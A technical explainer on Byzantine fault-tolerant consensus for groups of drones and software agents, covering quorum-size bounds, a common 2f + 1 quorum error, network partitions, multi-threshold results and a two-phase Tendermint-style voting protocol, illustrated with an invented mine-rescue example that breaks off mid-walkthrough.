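# Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus for groups of AI agents: quorum sizes, two-phase voting and safe halt when communication is lost

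## Which decisions need agreement, and how members of the group can fail

Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus is a family of methods that let a group of computers agree on a decision even if some of them are faulty, hacked or sending false messages. Researchers at SRI International developed the first of these methods in the late 1970s while designing a fault-tolerant aircraft computer for NASA. Blockchain designers later adopted them, and engineers now propose them for groups of drones, robots and software agents that must act without a human approving each step.

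In an invented example used throughout, ten survey drones hover outside a damaged mine where people may be trapped. The mine has two entrances, site A and site B. The drones must choose one, because rotor wash from both directions could bring down the roof between them. No operator is in radio range, so the drones have to decide for themselves.

Each drone is an agent, a member of the group that can both vote and act. A vote is a message in which a drone names the site it supports. The drones follow a protocol, a fixed set of rules for sending and counting votes, and a drone is correct as long as it follows those rules. The protocol must meet three requirements. Agreement means that no two correct drones decide on different sites. Validity means that the decision depends on what the drones preferred at the start, which rules out a protocol that always picks A. *Consensus in the Presence of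 Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) uses a version of validity in which, if all members start with the same value, that value must be the decision. This version still permits the group to decide on B when nine drones start out for A and one for B. Termination means that every correct drone eventually decides.

### Crashing and lying

The mildest failure is a crash fault, in which an agent stops and sends nothing false. A compromised agent, which may do anything, including lying and colluding with others, is called Byzantine. Dwork and colleagues place omission faults between these two. An agent with an omission fault follows the rules but loses some of the messages it sends or receives, as a drone with a failing radio would.

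Suppose the drones hold a plain majority vote. Every drone sends its preferred site to the other nine, counts ten votes including its own, and flies to the winner. Eight of the drones are correct, and four of them prefer site A while four prefer site B. The other two are compromised, and they send "A" to the drones that prefer A and "B" to the drones that prefer B. The first four drones each count six votes to four for A, and the other four each count six to four for B. All eight count correctly, yet four enter site A and four enter site B. Sending contradictory messages to different recipients is called equivocation, and it does more damage here than any consistent lie could. If the two compromised drones had sent "A" to everyone, all eight correct drones would have gone to A.

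Crashes can also leave drones with different vote counts. If a drone crashes halfway through sending its vote, only some of the others receive it. But every vote that did arrive is genuine, so the surviving drones can correct the difference by forwarding the votes they have to each other over enough rounds. Forwarding helps much less against equivocation, because a compromised drone can also lie about the votes it received.

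In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) posed the problem for redundant processors that must agree on a clock time or a sensor reading. Without faults, the processors can exchange values and take an average. But a faulty processor can report different values to different peers, which then compute different averages. Lamport later recalled that, before this paper, people generally assumed a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty processor.

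Two years later the same three researchers retold the problem as a story about an army, because Lamport had concluded that a story was the best way to attract attention to it. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), a commanding general sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

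With three generals and unsigned messages, one traitor makes this impossible. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 1 hears the same messages as before, "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from Lieutenant 2, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the order to retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. More generally, tolerating f traitors with unsigned messages takes at least 3f + 1 generals.

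Hardware faults can also cause Byzantine behaviour. Lamport and colleagues gave the example of a faulty unit that puts a marginal voltage on a wire, which some processors read as a 0 and others as a 1. Byzantine behaviour is therefore possible even if nobody hacks the drones, though it may well be rarer.

### Safety, liveness and time

Computer scientists divide the requirements on such a system into safety and liveness properties. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes a safety property as one under which some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property as one under which some "good thing" eventually does. A breach of safety happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be repaired afterwards. No finite wait breaches liveness, because the good thing may still happen. In consensus, safety means that no two correct agents decide differently, and liveness means that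 they eventually decide. Dwork and colleagues also count validity under safety. If ten drones hover outside the mine for an hour without deciding, they have kept safety and have not yet violated liveness.

Under these definitions, "decide within twenty minutes" is a safety property, even though it sounds like a liveness requirement, because once the twenty minutes have passed no later event can correct the failure. A protocol with proven liveness may therefore still miss every deadline that matters to its owner, which is a problem for anything that runs on batteries.

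How much a protocol can guarantee depends on what its designer assumes about time. In a synchronous system, there are known upper limits on how long a message takes and on how much faster one processor runs than another. If a vote has not arrived within the limit, the other members can conclude that the sender did not send it or is faulty. An asynchronous system has no such limits. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous system if even one member may silently crash. The result holds even if no member lies and the network eventually delivers every message, because members cannot tell a crashed member from a slow one. The proof starts from a state in which both outcomes are still possible and shows that some order of steps and deliveries can keep both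 possible forever. Such an order may be very improbable, and a protocol that makes random choices can avoid the impossibility result by promising a decision only with probability one.

Dwork and colleagues introduced partial synchrony as a compromise, and it fits radio links best. In one version, message delay has a fixed but unknown limit. In the other, the limit is known but starts to hold only at some unknown time, before which messages may arrive late or not at all. The limit then needs to hold only long enough for the protocol to finish.

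The group cannot avoid this problem by choosing a timeout and treating any drone that misses it as faulty. Dwork and colleagues explained that if the timeout is too short, every correct member may soon count as faulty, and the guarantees do not cover what faulty members do. Protocols for partial synchrony instead keep safety however badly the network behaves, and guarantee a decision only once it settles. The 2007 Dijkstra Prize citation, published by the distributed computing conference DISC, credits their paper with helping people see that safety and the guarantee of a decision can be separated. A jammer can therefore delay the drones' choice of site but cannot make the group enter both sites. No protocol can guarantee a decision within twenty minutes along with agreement and validity, because the jamming may last longer than that.

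### A test for what deserves a vote

Voting takes time and messages, and it stops when communication is lost, so a good design votes on as little as possible. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) sorts decisions by what they rule out. A decision is fateful if it removes a possibility that no remaining option covers, and incidental otherwise. Declaring one of two candidates the winner of an election is fateful, and so is closing the polls early, because that excludes every result a late ballot would have produced. Announcing that nobody has a majority yet is incidental, because any later result can build on it. At the mine, entering site A is fateful. Adding a photograph of the hillside to a shared map is incidental, because the map comes out the same whatever order the photographs arrive in.

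Even a decision with serious consequences may not need a vote. Two agents can conflict over a choice only if both can make it, so the designer can avoid the conflict by giving each choice a single owner. Hellerstein's example is a database in which one machine owns each record and orders the changes to it without coordinating with the others. *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for money. If only one party can withdraw from each account, the group can prevent double spending without consensus. If several parties share an account, only those parties need consensus among themselves.

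A compromised account owner could still equivocate by sending one payment order to half the group and a contradictory order to the other half. Guerraoui and colleagues address this with secure broadcast, a weaker tool than consensus, which ensures that correct members do not end up with different versions of a message. But no broadcast stops an owner from misusing its authority. Such misuse is tolerable when the owner is spending its own money, but much less so when one drone alone can drop a heavy payload. In that case, a vote can also keep a single compromised agent from acting on its own.

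The group should vote on an action if it cannot undo the action and would not trust one member to order it, if the action rules out something another member might do at the same time, or if several members share the authority for it.

| Kind of act | Robots | Software agents | Vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Dropping a payload | Deleting the last backup of a database | Yes |
| Mutually exclusive | Entering site A or site B | Releasing one of two incompatible versions of a program | Yes |
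| Shared authority | Expelling a drone from the group | Paying from an account that several agents can use | Yes, among those who share the authority |
| Easily corrected | Steering, spacing, averaging wind readings | Editing a private draft, averaging estimates of server load | Usually not |

Spacing and averaging, in the last row, can skip the vote because the errors are small and each drone can correct them from its own sensors a moment later, long before a vote would finish. The exemption doesn't rest on rough agreement being easier to reach than exact agreement. Lamport and colleagues showed that getting all loyal lieutenants to attack within ten minutes of each other takes the same share of loyal generals as getting them to obey an identical order. A compromised drone can still drag a shared average towards a false value, but taking the median limits how far. If a critical decision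 depends on an average, such as an estimate of which end of the roof is weaker, the drones also need to agree on that average.

Most of the clashes between software agents that researchers have documented so far involve no malice. *Position* (2026), which argues for better control of simultaneous actions in multi-agent systems, describes an agent that reads a plan, misses another agent's correction to it, and continues with the old version. *CoAgent* (2026) cites an audit of more than 200 records of multi-agent runs in which over a third of the failures came from misalignment between agents, including cases where agents worked on the same resource unaware of each other. Using locks or dividing the files between agents may be enough in many of these cases. A Byzantine vote is justified where one agent's false message could by itself send money or release code.

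In *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, Ju (2026) counted a task as needing coordination only if new information could overturn an earlier conclusion. By that standard, 74% of 65 business workflows and 42% of 13,417 occupational tasks could be done correctly without coordination. These figures are rough, because they depend on how Ju divided the work into steps and because a language model classified the occupational tasks. They do suggest that a group that votes on everything is probably wasting much of its effort.

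### What agreement leaves open

Even when the protocol works, the correct drones may all go to the same wrong site. Lamport and colleagues noted that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution to the generals' problem can only make all the processors use the same value. They also wanted to prevent a few traitors from pushing the loyal generals into a bad plan, but found "bad plan" hard to define, so they used majority voting. They argued that traitors can swing a majority only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither option could be called bad. That argument is reasonable if the generals are good judges of the battlefield, but at the mine, a split of four against four may just mean that half the drones have misread the roof.

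Some proposals for AI don't clearly distinguish between following the protocol and judging the situation correctly. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) recommend running several AI models side by side and acting only on what enough of them accept. They write that "agreement on a correct outcome" is assured as long as most of the modules are correct. In one of their examples, four of the five modules in a self-driving car take an object on the road for a plastic bag, the fifth takes it for a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. If the fifth module was right, the other four were still correct in the protocol's sense, because they sent and counted their votes according to the rules, and the car acted on their mistake. The same would happen with ten drones that had the same outdated map.

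## How many agents and how many votes

At the mine, a plain majority vote sent four correct drones to each site, because two compromised drones could complete a majority on both sides. The group can prevent this by requiring more matching votes before anyone acts. Let n be the number of agents that can vote, f the number of compromised agents the group should tolerate, and q the number of matching votes an agent must see before it decides. Any q agents whose votes match form a quorum. If q is too small, compromised agents can help form two conflicting quorums, and if it is too large, they can block every decision by staying silent.

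### Deriving the bound

Suppose one quorum of q agents votes for site A and another votes for site B. Together they cast 2q votes, but the group has only n agents, so at least 2q − n agents must belong to both quorums. With ten drones and a quorum of seven, at least four drones must have voted for both sites.

A correct drone votes for only one site in a given round, and the voting phases in the next section extend that rule across rounds. Every drone that voted for both sites is therefore compromised. If the overlap contains at least f + 1 drones, the compromised ones cannot fill it, and the two quorums cannot both exist. Safety therefore requires:

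2q − n ≥ f + 1

Liveness limits q from above. Compromised drones may never vote, and the others cannot tell a silent drone from one whose messages are late. A drone that waits for more than n − f votes may wait forever, so:

q ≤ n − f

Putting the largest permitted quorum, n − f, into the safety condition gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, which simplifies to n ≥ 3f + 1. The smallest quorum that satisfies the safety condition is half of n + f + 1, rounded up:

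q = ⌈(n + f + 1)/2⌉

For ten drones, this gives f = 3 and q = 7.

A group needs ten drones to tolerate three compromised ones because the drones whose votes are missing may not be the compromised ones. Seven votes for A may come from four correct drones and the three compromised ones while the other three correct drones are out of radio contact. The compromised drones could then also vote for B with the three missing drones, but B would get only six votes.

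Lamport and colleagues also derived the 3f + 1 bound, but only for unsigned messages. Signatures remove that bound when messages arrive on time. Under partial synchrony, where messages may be late for an unknown period, the bound stays at 3f + 1 even with signatures, unless the designer uses special hardware or makes stronger assumptions about the network.

The table below gives the largest f for each group size and the smallest quorum for that f. The last two columns show what happens with a quorum of 2f + 1 votes instead.

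| Agents (n) | Compromised agents tolerated (f) | Quorum (q) | Smallest overlap (2q − n) | 2f + 1 | Smallest overlap with 2f + 1 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 11 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 12 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
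| 13 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

The value of f rises only at 4, 7, 10 and 13 agents, but adding an agent between those sizes can still help. A fifth agent raises the quorum to four and the minimum overlap between two quorums to three, so even two compromised agents cannot cause conflicting decisions. With a sixth agent, the quorum stays at four, so the group can decide even when two agents are silent.

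Small groups get little protection. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) applies the bound to software agents that negotiate only with the services they depend on directly. A service typically calls about four others, which makes a group of five. A group of that size tolerates one compromised member, while a group of three tolerates none.

The formula also assumes that each vote comes from a different agent. If one attacker can register ten agents, that attacker alone could control more than f votes. Goujon's design therefore counts only peers that have a verified machine identity and are not in quarantine, and it assumes a cap on the share of peers any one adversary can control.

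A simple majority fails these conditions. With nine drones and a quorum of five, two majorities may share only one drone. If that drone is compromised, it can vote for A with four correct drones and for B with the other four, giving each option five votes. In a group with an even number of members, two majorities share at least two members, which is why splitting the ten drones took two compromised ones.

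### The 2f + 1 error

Descriptions of Byzantine voting often give the quorum as 2f + 1. This is correct for a group of exactly 3f + 1 agents, the size used in most textbook examples, but it causes problems if a designer changes the group size and keeps the same quorum.

Suppose there are five agents, one of them compromised, and a decision requires a quorum of three votes. Two correct agents prefer A, two prefer B, and the compromised agent votes for both. Each option gets three votes, so the correct agents reach different decisions. With a quorum of four, neither option would pass until an agent changed its vote. Six agents with a quorum of three are even less safe, because two quorums need not share a member. Three agents could choose A and three B even if none were compromised.

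The error also appears in material written for AI agents. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Consensus* is a published skill file, a set of instructions that an AI agent can load for a particular kind of task. It states that a swarm of 87 agents can tolerate 28 compromised ones if decisions require 2f + 1 votes, which is 57. But two sets of 57 agents may share only 27 agents, and all 27 could be compromised. If the 28 compromised agents vote for both A and B, each option needs only 29 more votes. The swarm has 59 correct agents, so 29 could vote for A and another 29 for B, and both would pass.

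The correct quorum is 58. Each side would then need 30 correct agents, or 60 in all, which is one more than the swarm has. A quorum of 57 would have been right for 85 agents, but the guarantee fails with two more agents. An attacker could exploit this only if at least 27 agents colluded and the rest split evenly or nearly so, but according to the file, the swarm can withstand 28 colluding agents. The file's sample code also registers five voters and accepts a change with three votes, which is one too few if all five vote.

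Goujon avoids the mistake by stating the general condition, 2q − n > f, and giving q = 2f + 1 only for the case where n = 3f + 1. A designer who recomputes q from n and f whenever the group changes size will still get a correct quorum size.

### When the group splits in two

A ridge or a jammer may split the drones into two groups that cannot exchange messages. At most one group can decide, even if the compromised drones use stronger radios to reach both groups and vote for A in one and for B in the other.

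Compromised drones can supply up to f of the votes on each side, so each side needs at least q − f correct drones, and the two sides together need 2(q − f). If f drones are compromised, the group has n − f correct drones, which is fewer than 2(q − f) when the safety condition 2q − n ≥ f + 1 holds, so the two sides cannot both reach a quorum. With ten drones, three of them compromised, and a quorum of seven, each side needs four correct drones. That makes eight, and the group has only seven. If fewer than three drones are compromised, each side has fewer false votes and needs even more correct ones.

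*Odontoceti* (2025), which describes a consensus protocol for blockchains, reaches the same contradiction by counting members. Two conflicting quorums in a group of 3f + 1 would each need f + 1 correct members, and adding the f compromised members gives 3f + 2, one more than the group contains.

The proof does not guarantee that either side will decide. If all ten drones are correct but the ridge splits them into two groups of five, neither group can collect seven votes, so both must wait.

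It also requires both sides to use the same n, which has to be the total number of members, not the number that a drone can currently hear. Suppose each half of the divided group excludes the missing drones and recalculates for a group of five. The quorum drops to four on both sides, so one half can enter site A while the other enters site B. The skill file's checklist recommends something close to this, since it tells designers to exclude agents from the voter pool when their regular status messages stop. If each half of a divided swarm kept its own voter pool and recalculated the quorum from it, each would exclude the other.

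Once more than f agents are compromised, the number of possible conflicting decisions grows slowly at first and then quickly. *How to Tame Multiple Spending in Decentralized Cryptocurrencies* (2022) proves that if t agents are compromised, there can be at most (n − t)/(q − t) quorums, rounded down, no two of which share a correct agent. Each of these quorums could reach a different decision. In a group of 100 with a quorum of 67, only one decision is possible with up to 33 compromised agents, but two conflicting decisions are possible with 34 to 50, five with 60, and 34 with 66.

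### Choosing a larger quorum

A designer may set q higher than the formula requires. For any q, up to 2q − n − 1 compromised agents cannot cause conflicting decisions, and up to n − q silent agents cannot block a decision. Each vote added to the quorum enlarges both of the quorums that would have to conflict, so it raises the safety limit by two and lowers the liveness limit by one. The ten drones have these options:

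| Quorum (q) | Compromised drones that cannot cause a conflict | Silent drones that cannot block a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 |

With a quorum of eight, five compromised drones cannot send the group into both sites, but three can keep it from entering either by refusing to vote. Drones that have crashed or are out of radio range also count towards those three. With a quorum of nine, the group cannot enter either site if two drones run out of battery.

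The main reason to accept this is that a group can recover from a stall but not from a breach of safety. *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* (Neu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2023) argues that an operator can restore liveness fairly easily by removing the compromised members. It adds that for large payments, business lost to downtime may do less harm than double-spending. At the mine, a stalled group can still choose a site once the jamming ends, but nobody can undo a roof collapse.

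Attackers may also have more to gain from breaking safety than from stalling the system. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019) defines "alive-but-corrupt" members, which try to cause conflicting decisions but otherwise help the system run, perhaps because they earn fees from it. Only the safety limit has to cover such members, so a larger quorum is less likely to stall the system when the faulty members are of this kind. The assumption suits a payment network better than the drones, because someone who wants the rescue to fail would be happy to see it stall.

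How much a larger quorum is worth also depends on how often each kind of failure happens. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, put probabilities on the safety and liveness conditions of PBFT, a widely used Byzantine protocol from 1999. They assumed that each machine fails independently with a probability of 1%, and they counted every failed machine as possibly lying:

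| Machines | Quorum | Safe | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| 5 | 4 | 99.9990% | 99.90% |
| 7 | 5 | 99.997% | 99.997% |
| 8 | 6 | 99.99993% | 99.995% |

The group of five is safer than the group of seven, even though it tolerates one fewer compromised machine under the standard formula. In both groups, a conflict is possible only if at least three machines fail, and three failures are less likely among five machines than among seven. However, the group of five is slightly more likely to get stuck without reaching a decision.

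The same calculation for ten drones gives a chance of about 1 in 500,000 that a conflict becomes possible with a quorum of seven, and about 1 in 5 billion with a quorum of eight. Raising the quorum from seven to eight also raises the chance that too few correct drones remain to decide, from about 1 in 500,000 to about 1 in 9,000. These figures assume that drones fail independently, which would not hold if an attack hit their shared software.

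Frank and colleagues also cite figures from Google, where about 4% of servers fail in an ordinary way each year, while only about 0.01% of processors silently compute wrong results. Under jamming, agents probably stop responding even more often. A larger quorum therefore protects against rare wrong results but makes the more common failures to respond more disruptive. That seems worthwhile when a wrong action would do vastly more harm than a delay, but not when the harms are similar.

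The group can require more votes for decisions with higher stakes. Malkhi and colleagues point out that someone moving a million dollars can wait for more votes than someone moving five dollars. The drones could likewise require nine votes to enter the mine but only seven to change their search pattern.

If one protocol uses both numbers, the drones can tolerate fewer compromised members than the table suggests. Suppose they use quorums of seven for the protocol's internal steps and require nine votes only for the final commitment to a site. A conflict then requires a quorum of nine and a quorum of seven to overlap only in compromised drones. The smallest possible overlap is 9 + 7 − 10 = 6, so the drones are safe against five compromised members instead of seven.

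Neu and colleagues remove this weakness by adding a round of voting in which each member locks onto the first result it accepts and never votes for anything inconsistent with it. A conflict then needs two of the large quorums, which restores the limit of seven. In a test on about four and a half months of data from the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, the extra round added about 4.25 minutes to each confirmation. The extra safety could matter for Ethereum, where a single organisation controlled more than a third of the voting members in June 2023.

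### Separate limits for safety and liveness

So far, the limits come from counting votes, and a cleverer protocol might conceivably do better. Momose and Ren (2021), in *Multi-Threshold Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, gave safety and liveness their own thresholds and worked out which combinations any protocol can achieve. Antonino, Durand and Roscoe, in *Hierarchical Consensus*, state the result for partial synchrony. If a protocol is safe with up to t_safe compromised agents, and both safe and live with up to t_live, then:

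t_safe + 2·t_live < n

Suppose someone claims that a protocol for ten drones is safe with four compromised members and live with three. This breaks the rule because 4 + 2 × 3 is not less than 10. To see why the claim fails, suppose four drones are compromised and a jammer splits the six correct ones into two groups of three. Each group can still communicate with the compromised drones, so it hears from seven drones including itself. The other three may have crashed, so a live protocol must let the group decide without them. If the first group's members all prefer A and the second group's all prefer B, the compromised drones can tell the first group they support A and the second that they support B. Each group then hears support for only one option and must choose it, so the correct drones make conflicting decisions whatever protocol they use.

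Vote counting already reaches this limit. With ten drones, a quorum of seven preserves safety with up to three faulty drones and liveness with up to three. For a quorum of eight, those numbers are five and two, and for a quorum of nine, they are seven and one. In each case, the safety number plus twice the liveness number is nine. A designer who wants more safety without giving up liveness has to add members or change the assumptions.

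One such assumption is that messages arrive on time. Momose and Ren describe a protocol that stays safe with up to two thirds of its members compromised when this holds, and up to one third when it doesn't. Its liveness limit is one third in both cases. For a group that usually has good radio contact, the protocol adds safety without making the group easier to block.

A larger quorum does less for validity, the requirement that the decision reflect what the members wanted. In *Multi-Threshold Asynchronous Reliable Broadcast and Consensus*, Hirt, Kastrati and Liu-Zhang (2021) used separate thresholds for validity (t_v), agreement and termination (t_t). They found that consensus in an asynchronous network requires 2·t_v + t_t < n, in addition to a limit like the one above.

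The new condition is needed because a drone may have to decide after hearing from only n − t_t members. If t_v of these are lying, the honest ones must outnumber them, or the drone cannot tell which group is honest. A quorum of eight tolerates two silent drones, so validity can hold against at most three compromised ones. With five compromised drones, the correct ones still cannot end up at different sites, but the attackers may be able to choose the site for everyone. Raising q protects the group much better against splitting than against manipulation.

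In very large groups, separate thresholds can also greatly reduce communication. Thousands of software agents cannot all exchange votes efficiently, so some systems draw a random committee to vote for everyone. The committee must be large enough that it almost never includes too many compromised agents. Antonino and colleagues considered a population with 68% honest agents and accepted a one in 10^18 chance of failure. Keeping the compromised share of the committee below one half then requires 543 members, while keeping it below one third requires 94,366, because one third is barely above the 32% in the population.

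They therefore let a small committee decide first, with a high safety threshold but no guarantee that it will finish, and a larger committee takes over if the small one gets stuck. The larger committee must preserve anything the small one may already have decided, which requires a stricter limit on the small committee, 2·t_safe + t_live < n. The small committee can still stay safe with almost half its members compromised.

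### Quorums that are not defined by counting

The rules so far treat agents as interchangeable. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) gives the general theory, which does not. It considers servers that keep copies of the same data. A client writes a value to one quorum, and another client later reads it from a different quorum. The reader can find the latest value only if the two quorums share a correct server.

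In place of the number f, Malkhi and Reiter use a list of "fail-prone" sets, each containing servers that might be compromised together. The designer assumes that one of these sets contains all the servers that are compromised. For signed data, a quorum system must satisfy two conditions:

- No fail-prone set contains the whole overlap of any two quorums.
- For every fail-prone set, at least one quorum avoids it completely.

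If the fail-prone sets are all the groups of f servers, these conditions give the familiar n > 3f and q = ⌈(n + f + 1)/2⌉. They also apply when the fail-prone sets are much less regular. Malkhi and Reiter state that a suitable quorum system exists exactly when no three fail-prone sets together cover all the servers.

Suppose four suppliers built the ten drones, contributing four, three, two and one. An attacker who finds a flaw in one supplier's software can take over all of that supplier's drones. The fail-prone sets are then the four suppliers' fleets, and any three of them leave out at least one drone, so a quorum system exists. A quorum can consist of every drone from any three suppliers. Two such quorums share the complete fleets of at least two suppliers, and only one fleet can be compromised, so they have at least one uncompromised fleet in common. If the compromised fleet stops voting,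 the other three still form a quorum.

This arrangement survives the loss of the largest fleet, which has four drones, while ordinary counting tolerates only three compromised drones out of ten. But it depends heavily on its assumption. An attacker who takes over the two smallest fleets, with three drones between them, can make them vote for A with one of the larger fleets and for B with the other. A quorum of seven drones would prevent this. A single crashed drone in each of two fleets would also block every decision. Rules like this make sense when the designer knows a lot about how failures cluster, but they can be worse than counting if the designer is wrong.

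Quorums can also be much smaller than a majority. Malkhi and Reiter arrange servers in a square grid and define a quorum as one full column plus f + 1 full rows. The column of one quorum crosses every row of another, so the two share at least f + 1 servers. With 100 servers and f = 1, a quorum has 28 members, compared with 51 under ordinary counting. But a grid of this size tolerates at most four compromised servers, while counting tolerates up to 33.

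Their paper also shows that a group needs more servers when its data is unsigned. A compromised server can then invent a value, so a reader should believe only a value that at least f + 1 servers report. Any two quorums must therefore share at least 2f + 1 servers, which raises the quorum to ⌈(n + 2f + 1)/2⌉ and the minimum group size to 4f + 1. Ten drones that store shared data without signatures could tolerate two compromised members, compared with three if the data were signed. If readers also don't know which failures to expect and take the most common answer, the group needs at least 5f members.

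*Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) proves that in any safe protocol, two quorums must share at least one member that is not fully compromised, even if the protocol doesn't define quorums by a number of votes. Because the shared member can be partly compromised, some designs use fewer agents by relying on hardware that prevents a compromised agent from equivocating.

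In the systems above, one designer chooses the quorums for everyone. The payment network Stellar instead derives them from each participant's choice of whom to trust. *Deconstructing Stellar Consensus* (García-Pérez and Schett, 2019) defines a quorum in Stellar as a set that contains, for each of its members, enough of the participants that member trusts. If every participant in a group of 3f + 1 accepts any 2f + 1 members that include itself, then any 2f + 1 members form a quorum, as under the ordinary counting rule.

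But if their choices overlap too little, the network can split into parts that agree internally but contradict one another. García-Pérez and Schett describe agreement within each part as sufficient for Stellar's business applications, since each part keeps consistent records. It would not be sufficient for the drones, because one part might enter site A while another entered site B.

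## Running the two voting phases

With a quorum of seven among ten drones, two sites cannot both win the same vote, but there may be no winner. The drones may split five to five, or a jammer may block too many messages. The group then has to vote again, and some drones must change their votes for the second attempt to go better. This is dangerous because one drone may have seen seven votes the first time and already flown into the mine.

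Byzantine protocols divide the work into numbered periods called views. Each view has one leader, which proposes a value for the group to vote on. The agents usually take turns leading in a fixed order, so every agent knows who leads which view. The leader's vote counts no more than any other agent's.

### One view, step by step

The steps below are a simplified version of Tendermint, a consensus protocol for blockchains described in *The latest gossip on BFT consensus* (Buchman, Kwon and Milosevic, 2018).

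1. The leader signs a proposal for one value and sends it to all the other agents.
2. Each agent checks the proposal. If it is acceptable, the agent signs a first vote for it and sends the vote to everyone.
3. An agent that collects q matching first votes, including its own, holds a certificate. It locks on the value by storing the value, the view number and the certificate.
4. The agent then signs a second vote for the same value and sends it to everyone.
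5. An agent that collects q matching second votes acts on the decision. It also forwards those votes, so that agents that missed some of them can act too.
6. If an agent's timer runs out before it can act, it moves to the next view and reports its lock, if it has one, to the new leader. The new leader waits for these reports and proposes the value with the newest certificate. If nobody reports a certificate, it can propose anything.

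Each signed vote names the decision, the view, the phase and the value. If votes didn't name the decision, an attacker could reuse a vote about yesterday's search pattern, and if they didn't name the phase, it could pass off first votes as second votes. Signatures also let an agent verify a certificate without having received the votes directly. *TetraBFT* (Yu, Losa and Wang, 2024) presents a protocol that works without signatures, where forwarding a message doesn't prove who wrote it. The protocol needs four rounds of voting.

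The guarantees depend mostly on what a correct agent refuses to do:

- It never signs two different first votes, or two different second votes, in the same view.
- It never votes in a view that it has already left.
- It ignores proposals from anyone except the leader of its current view.
- It never casts a first vote against its lock, unless the proposal comes with a certificate for the new value from a later view than the lock.

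An agent should save its view number, its votes and its lock to permanent storage before it sends a vote. An uncompromised drone that loses its lock in a reboot may vote for the other site, and the designer then has to count it among the f compromised agents.

The check in step 2 matters because the leader may be compromised. If the drones accept any proposal that names a real entrance, a compromised leader can pick the site that nobody wanted. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), the paper that introduced PBFT, suggests a remedy for values that depend on the members' own readings. The leader collects signed values from 2f + 1 members and attaches them to the proposal, and everyone computes the result from them by a fixed rule, such as taking the median. At the mine, the leader would collect seven signed preferences and propose the site that most of them name.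 At most three of the seven can come from compromised drones, so if all the correct drones prefer site A, the proposal has to be A. This method adds one more exchange of messages.

### Why one phase is not enough

Suppose four drones use only the first vote, and each acts as soon as it receives three matching votes. All four are correct and vote for site B. Jamming blocks most of the messages, so only drone 3 receives enough votes, and it flies into B. The other three see no result and move to the next view, where the new leader prefers site A. No rule prevents them from voting for A, and three votes are enough, so they fly into A.

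No drone lied in this example. Drone 3 acted on information the others did not have, and the others were free to change their votes. Forbidding vote changes would not help, because a two-against-two split would then be permanent.

The second phase closes this gap by delaying the act until enough drones know about the certificate. Drone 3 now has to see three second votes before it flies, and every correct drone that cast one is locked on B. Their locks keep the others from choosing A even if they don't know that drone 3 has left.

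The same reasoning works for any number of views. Suppose q agents cast second votes for A in view 5, so some agent may have acted on A. Suppose also that another value, B, gets a certificate in a later view, and take the first view where this happens. The certificate needs q first votes, and by quorum intersection at least one of them comes from a correct agent that cast a second vote for A in view 5. That agent is still locked on A, because a lock only moves to a value with a newer certificate, and all the newer certificates so far were for A. It would vote for B only if the leader showed it a certificate for B from a view after its lock, and none exists yet. The agent therefore refuses, so B cannot get its certificate.

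Buchman and colleagues prove agreement for Tendermint in this way, and the proof uses no assumption about how fast messages travel.

### Four drones, one of them compromised

In this example, there are four drones, numbered 1 to 4, with a quorum of three. Drone 1 leads view 1, drone 2 leads view 2, and so on. Both sites pass every drone's checks. In the first run, the leader is correct, and drone 4 is compromised and stays silent.

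| Step | Messages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Drone 1 sends "view 1, site A" to drones 2, 3 and 4 | Drones 2 and 3 check it and accept |
| First votes | Drones 1, 2 and 3 each send a first vote for A to the other three | Each of them holds three votes, which form a certificate, and locks on A |
| Second votes | Drones 1, 2 and 3 each send a second vote for A to the other three | Each of them holds three second votes and flies to A |

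This takes 3 + 9 + 9 = 21 messages. If drone 4 voted for B instead of staying silent, the result would be the same, because B would have only one vote.

In the second run, drone 1 is compromised and equivocates, proposing A to drone 2 and B to drones 3 and 4. Drone 2 sends everyone a first vote for A, while drones 3 and 4 send first votes for B. Even with drone 1's vote, A can get only two votes, but B can get three. Drone 1 sends its vote for B to drone 3 alone. Drone 3 now has a certificate, so it locks on B and sends its second vote. Drones 2 and 4 have seen only two votes for B, so they do not lock. B therefore gets at most two second votes, from drones 1 and 3, and no drone acts.

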